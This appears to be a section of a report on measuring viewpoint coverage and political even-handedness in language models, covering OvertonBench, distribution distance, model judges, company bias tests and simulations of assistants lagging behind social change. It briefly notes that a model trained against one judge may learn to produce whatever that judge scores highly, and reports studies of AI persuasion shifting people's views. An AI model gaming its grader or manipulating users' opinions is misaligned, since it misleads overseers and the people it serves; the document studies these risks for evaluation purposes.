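*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes OvertonBench, a test in which people judge whether models' answers cover their views. The 1,208 participants were Americans, matched to the population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each answered three of 60 questions in their own words, voted on other people's answers, and rated from 1 to 5 how well each of eight models' answers represented their view. Software grouped people who voted alike, and a model's answer counted as covering a group's view if the group's members gave it an average rating of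 at least 4.

The eight models covered 39% of views on average, and all eight combined covered only 69%. The software found six views on gun control. Seven of the models covered none of them, and OpenAI's o4-mini covered two.

Part of the shortfall comes from the way the test counts views. About 60 people answered each question, and the software sometimes divided them into more than a dozen groups. The published figures for gay conversion therapy imply that two groups contained 50 of the 61 people, while the other eleven people were each counted as a separate group. An answer that satisfied both large groups scored only 0.15. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also report a score that weights each view by how many people hold it, and the same answer gets 0.82 on that measure. But the weighted average over all questions and models was only 0.48, so tiny groups don't explain most of the problem.

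Later scores come from model judges and smaller or altered versions of the test, so they are not directly comparable with the human ratings.

| Model | Coverage | Judged by | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.42 | People | All 60 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.40 | People | All 60 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.35 | People | All 60 |
| Grok 4 | 0.35 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15 political |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.33 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15 political |
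| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.19 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15 political |
| GPT-5.4, told to give several views | 0.44 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Adjusted version |
| Qwen3 (8 billion), trained to give several views | 0.43 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Adjusted version |

The last two scores come from Fu and colleagues, whose training method the previous section described.

Other tests take their list of views from what people have already written. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) split comments from about 1,200 Reddit threads into single claims and measured how many a model's answer covered. Answers covered fewer claims when the user revealed a belief. A reviewer pointed out that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, and Mundada and colleagues agreed to present the results as specific to Reddit.

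A model can also mention nearly every topic without reproducing the ways people combine them. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compared book reviews written by language models with real ones. Gemini 2.5, writing as different invented people, covered 98% of the topics that human reviewers raised. All the models covered considerably fewer of the perspectives, or combinations of topics, found in real reviews.

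The space each view gets also matters. An answer that mentions disabled drivers only in its last half-sentence includes their objection but hardly presents it fairly. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) therefore measures which arguments an answer includes, which come first and how much space each one gets.

### Matching the shares

Some norms specify proportions, such as a set of doctors that matches the workforce. Total variation distance measures how far a model's shares are from the target:

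distance = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

Here P(y) is the share of the model's outputs that give answer y, and Q(y) is the share of people who give it. The distance is 0 when all the shares match and 1 when the model and the people have no answers in common. A distance of 0.1 means a tenth of the outputs would have to change to match people's answers.

The table shows the distances calculated for the previous section's example, in which a model swaps the figures for two equally large regions. Option A is support for car-free streets.

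| | People choosing A | Model choosing A | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | ½ (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6 |
| Region 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | ½ (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6 |
| Both together | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The overall figure does not show either error, so an auditor has to choose in advance which groups to check, and the panel should have a say in that choice.

The distance can also be small when a model never gives one of the answers people choose. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 70% of people choose the first answer, 20% the second and 10% the third, while the model's shares are 70%, 30% and 0%. The distance is only 0.1, although the model never gives the third answer. A model with shares of 60%, 20% and 20% would have the same distance but give all three answers.

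The human shares are also estimates. In a random sample of 100 people, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so a distance of 0.05 from that sample may be due to sampling error alone. Checking more groups leaves fewer people in each, which widens the margin of error.

### Variety in stories and ideas

Open-ended writing has no fixed options to count. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, August 2026) compared models with people at thinking of new uses for common objects, listing words with unrelated meanings, and writing Harry Potter fan fiction.

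The researchers divided the human responses into two samples of equal size and used software to map every response by meaning. They counted a response in the first sample as reached if the second sample, or an equally large set of model outputs, contained one close to it in meaning.

| Share of human responses reached | New uses | Unrelated words | Fan fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| By other people | 89% | 89% | 89% |
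| By models, on average | 35% | 39% | 47% |
| By models set to high randomness | 50% | 55% | 53% |

On average, at least 94% of the models' outputs fell within the range of human responses, a higher share than for the second human sample. The outputs were concentrated near the middle of that range, and the models missed unusual responses most often. In the fan fiction, the passages they tended to miss included those with characters from outside the Harry Potter books and those in fragmentary prose. Combining the outputs of several models added little.

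The five models were small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to the best commercial systems. The comparison with a second human sample is still worth copying. It gives a realistic target, since even people reached only 89% of what others wrote.

### Accuracy and acceptance

After any change to the model, the developer should ask it the same set of factual questions again, since training for one quality can damage another. The developer should also check the facts in balanced answers, because a chatbot could give every side of the car-free streets dispute equal space and get the traffic counts wrong for all of them. The answers should not misrepresent how good the evidence is for each claim.

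Finally, the developer should show the outputs to people who helped set the norm. They could compare outputs from the old and new models without knowing which is which, then say whether each one follows the approved rule. The developer should break down the results by opinion group, since the most informative judgments will come from those who lost the vote. If they accept the outputs as a fair application of a rule they opposed, the norm has some legitimacy.

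Models that cover more views may be less widely accepted. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their scores with an earlier study in which people judged how politically slanted the same models seemed. Models that covered more views tended to seem more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41. With only seven models, that could easily be chance, but a plausible explanation is that a bland answer can seem neutral because it leaves out the views that would annoy someone.

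### When one model judges another

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so most of these tests use a model as the judge. Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested this approach by having Gemini 2.5 Pro predict people's ratings. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.66 points on the five-point scale, only slightly better than the 0.70-point error from averaging the same person's ratings of the other models' answers.

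The reported correlation between the human ranking of models and the ranking with the judge's predictions is 0.88. But that figure comes from replacing only one model's human ratings at a time with the judge's predictions. Comparing the published human and predicted scores directly gives a correlation of only about 0.26. Most of the disagreement concerns Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which people ranked seventh of eight and the judge ranked first. Without that model, the correlation is about 0.68.

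A judge may also favour models related to it. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trained models on targets from one Claude model and scored them with another, and warns that the gains may partly reflect the judge's preference for the style of a related model. A judge does not always favour its relatives, since Gemini 2.5 Pro gave Gemini 3 Pro the lowest score of the eleven models in its table.

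Two graders can also apply the same instructions differently. When Anthropic had GPT-5 grade answers to 250 prompts to check its Claude grader, the two graders' results differed most for Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes called a pair of answers even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user asked.

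A developer should use judge models from at least two companies and have people grade a random sample of outputs, plus the cases on which the judges disagree. The developer should not test a model with the same judge used to train it, because the model may have learned to produce whatever that judge scores highly.

### The companies' tests of political even-handedness

Anthropic has published assessments of political bias for each of its models since February 2025, and in November 2025 it released an automated version of its test. The test uses pairs of requests on the same topic from opposing political sides, such as requests for essays for and against a policy, and the public set contains 1,350 pairs. A judge model rates whether the two answers are equally good, and scores each for refusal and for hedging, such as added caveats and counterarguments. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the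 judge, and its results put that same model roughly level with Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Plushcap.

Newer models score much lower on a stricter test. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* scored models on Anthropic's measure and also checked whether their tone and helpfulness stayed consistent across opposing prompts.

| Model | Even-handed by Anthropic's measure | Consistent tone | Consistent helpfulness |
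|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% | 71.5% |

Three of these models score close to the maximum on the first measure, but their tone is consistent only about 40% of the time. Newer models aren't clearly better on tone. Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, scored 48.6%.

OpenAI's October 2025 test measures bias in single answers. It uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from liberal to conservative, and scores run from 0 (no bias) to 1. MediaPost reports worst-case scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, with GPT-5 models scoring about 30% lower than earlier ones. Even OpenAI's reference answers did not score zero. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reports that GPT-5 still showed moderate bias on emotionally charged prompts. The Decoder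 notes that strongly liberal prompts triggered more bias than conservative ones.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of its live responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so this figure understates the rate among political responses. If about 6% of responses were political, as in Anthropic's American sample, that rate would be up to about 0.17%. This would still be low, though OpenAI used its own grader to identify bias.

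Neither test shows that a model follows a norm the public has agreed on. Anthropic's test rewards equal treatment, so two equally poor essays could pass. Equal treatment is also wrong when one side's factual claim is false. The test focuses on American politics and single exchanges. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* states that the company began with American English and left out answers that rely on web search, where the choice of sources could introduce bias. Both tests cover only text.

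The companies also have a commercial reason to publish good scores. Fortune (2025) notes that Anthropic publicised its results while the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI". Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that Anthropic admits there is no agreed way to define or measure political bias. The panel could define it for its own city, and the developer could then test against that definition.

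### How norms go out of date

A model can keep passing every test of a rule that no longer suits the people it serves. For example, a default based on the medical workforce becomes inaccurate as more women qualify. Opinions can change too. If traders find that their takings rose during a trial closure, some will change their minds about it.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a July paper from Google DeepMind, used a mathematical model to study what happens when AI assistants lag behind such changes. Each simulated person has an assistant that keeps a record of their values. In simplified form, the two change as follows at each step:

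change in the assistant's record = λ × (person's values − record)

change in the person's values = α × (record − person's values) + w × (values suited to current conditions − person's values)

Here λ is how quickly the assistant updates its record, α is how strongly it pulls the person toward that record, and w is how quickly the person learns from experience. The full model adds the influence of friends and some random variation. Without those, and with conditions changing by a steady amount v at each step, the equations imply that people end up behind by:

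lag = (v / w) × (1 + α / λ)

With v = 0.01 and w = 0.1, a person without an assistant lags by 0.1. With an assistant that pulls fairly hard (α = 0.2) and updates slowly (λ = 0.05), the person lags by 0.5, five times as much. The lag keeps growing if the record never changes, and a written norm that nobody revises is similar to such a record.

The researchers' model can produce what they call a trust trap, in which a person and an assistant fall behind together while the person remains satisfied. This happens because people in the model use an assistant more when it agrees with them, whether or not either is up to date. Customer satisfaction is therefore a poor sign that a norm still works.

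The model is a simulation with no data on real users, so it can't predict how fast this would happen. It also assumes that some set of values suits each community's conditions best. Tomašev and colleagues say they draw no ethical conclusions and note that resisting social change can be a moral duty. A default about car-free streets should follow informed opinion, but protection from sexual images made without consent should not end because most people have lost interest in it.

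### A cycle of revision

A workable cycle needs triggers set in advance, so that revision doesn't depend on whether the developer wants it. The panel could adopt a schedule like this one.

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The developer releases a new model | Repeat all the checks with the same requests, plus some new ones |
| A statistic behind the norm changes | Update the figure without a vote, if the panel approved the method |
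| A law changes or a new position appears | Ask the panel to rule on that point |
| One group's acceptance falls sharply | Investigate, then ask the panel whether to change the rule or the training |
| Two years pass | Hold a fresh consultation on the whole norm |

The follow-up consultation should use a new random sample, since the original members may feel committed to their own rule. Repeating some of the original questions word for word would show whether opinions have changed. Participants should also see typical outputs and the latest test results, including failures.

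The developer should keep a public record of every change, with the old and new wording, the reasons, the votes by opinion group and the test scores before and after. When it has to fix a harmful default overnight, the fix should appear in the record at once and expire after perhaps 60 days unless the panel confirms it. Under that rule, xAI's 2025 edits to Grok's politics would have been public and temporary.

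Anyone affected should be able to appeal, including people who appear in outputs but never use the product. They would submit the output and the rule they think it breaks. A small body, including former panel members but no employees of the developer, would reply with reasons by a fixed deadline. It could order a correction or refer the rule itself to the next consultation. Its decisions would become worked examples for the written rules, so similar complaints would not need separate hearings. The developer would have to commit in advance to follow these decisions, because otherwise it could ignore them.

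### When the model shapes the opinions used to check it

All of this assumes that public opinion is independent of the model, which becomes less true as more people use it. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which writing with an opinionated model shifted people's views on policy, and in which GPT-4, given basic facts about its opponent, was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time. In another experiment, short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This influence can make people's beliefs more accurate, but it also makes later surveys harder to interpret.

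Suppose residents hold three positions on car-free streets in equal numbers, and a popular chatbot presents only two. Its coverage is 0.67. If the third position loses supporters because people rarely encounter it, a later survey may find too few to list it. The chatbot's coverage then rises to 1, although its answers haven't changed. The distance between the chatbot's shares for each position and the public's can shrink in the same way.

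Models can also influence the tests more directly. For 45 of OvertonBench's 60 questions, a small OpenAI model wrote the first statements that early participants voted on. The researchers based these statements on the style and values of real people's answers to other questions, which limits the model's influence, but a consultation on a norm should start with statements that people wrote.

To detect this influence, an organiser can keep survey results from before the model became popular, along with a record of positions that have since lost support and when and how fast they declined. It can also ask people for their opinion before showing them any output, and include people who don't use the model. Comparing users with non-users is not enough, because the two groups may have differed from the start.

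A randomised trial would give stronger evidence. The developer could randomly assign volunteers to receive either the usual answers or answers that include more positions for six months, then survey both groups. If their opinions diverged, the panel would know that the default was changing opinion and could decide whether to keep it. The trial would still underestimate the effect, because volunteers talk to people outside their group and use other chatbots that may leave out the same positions.
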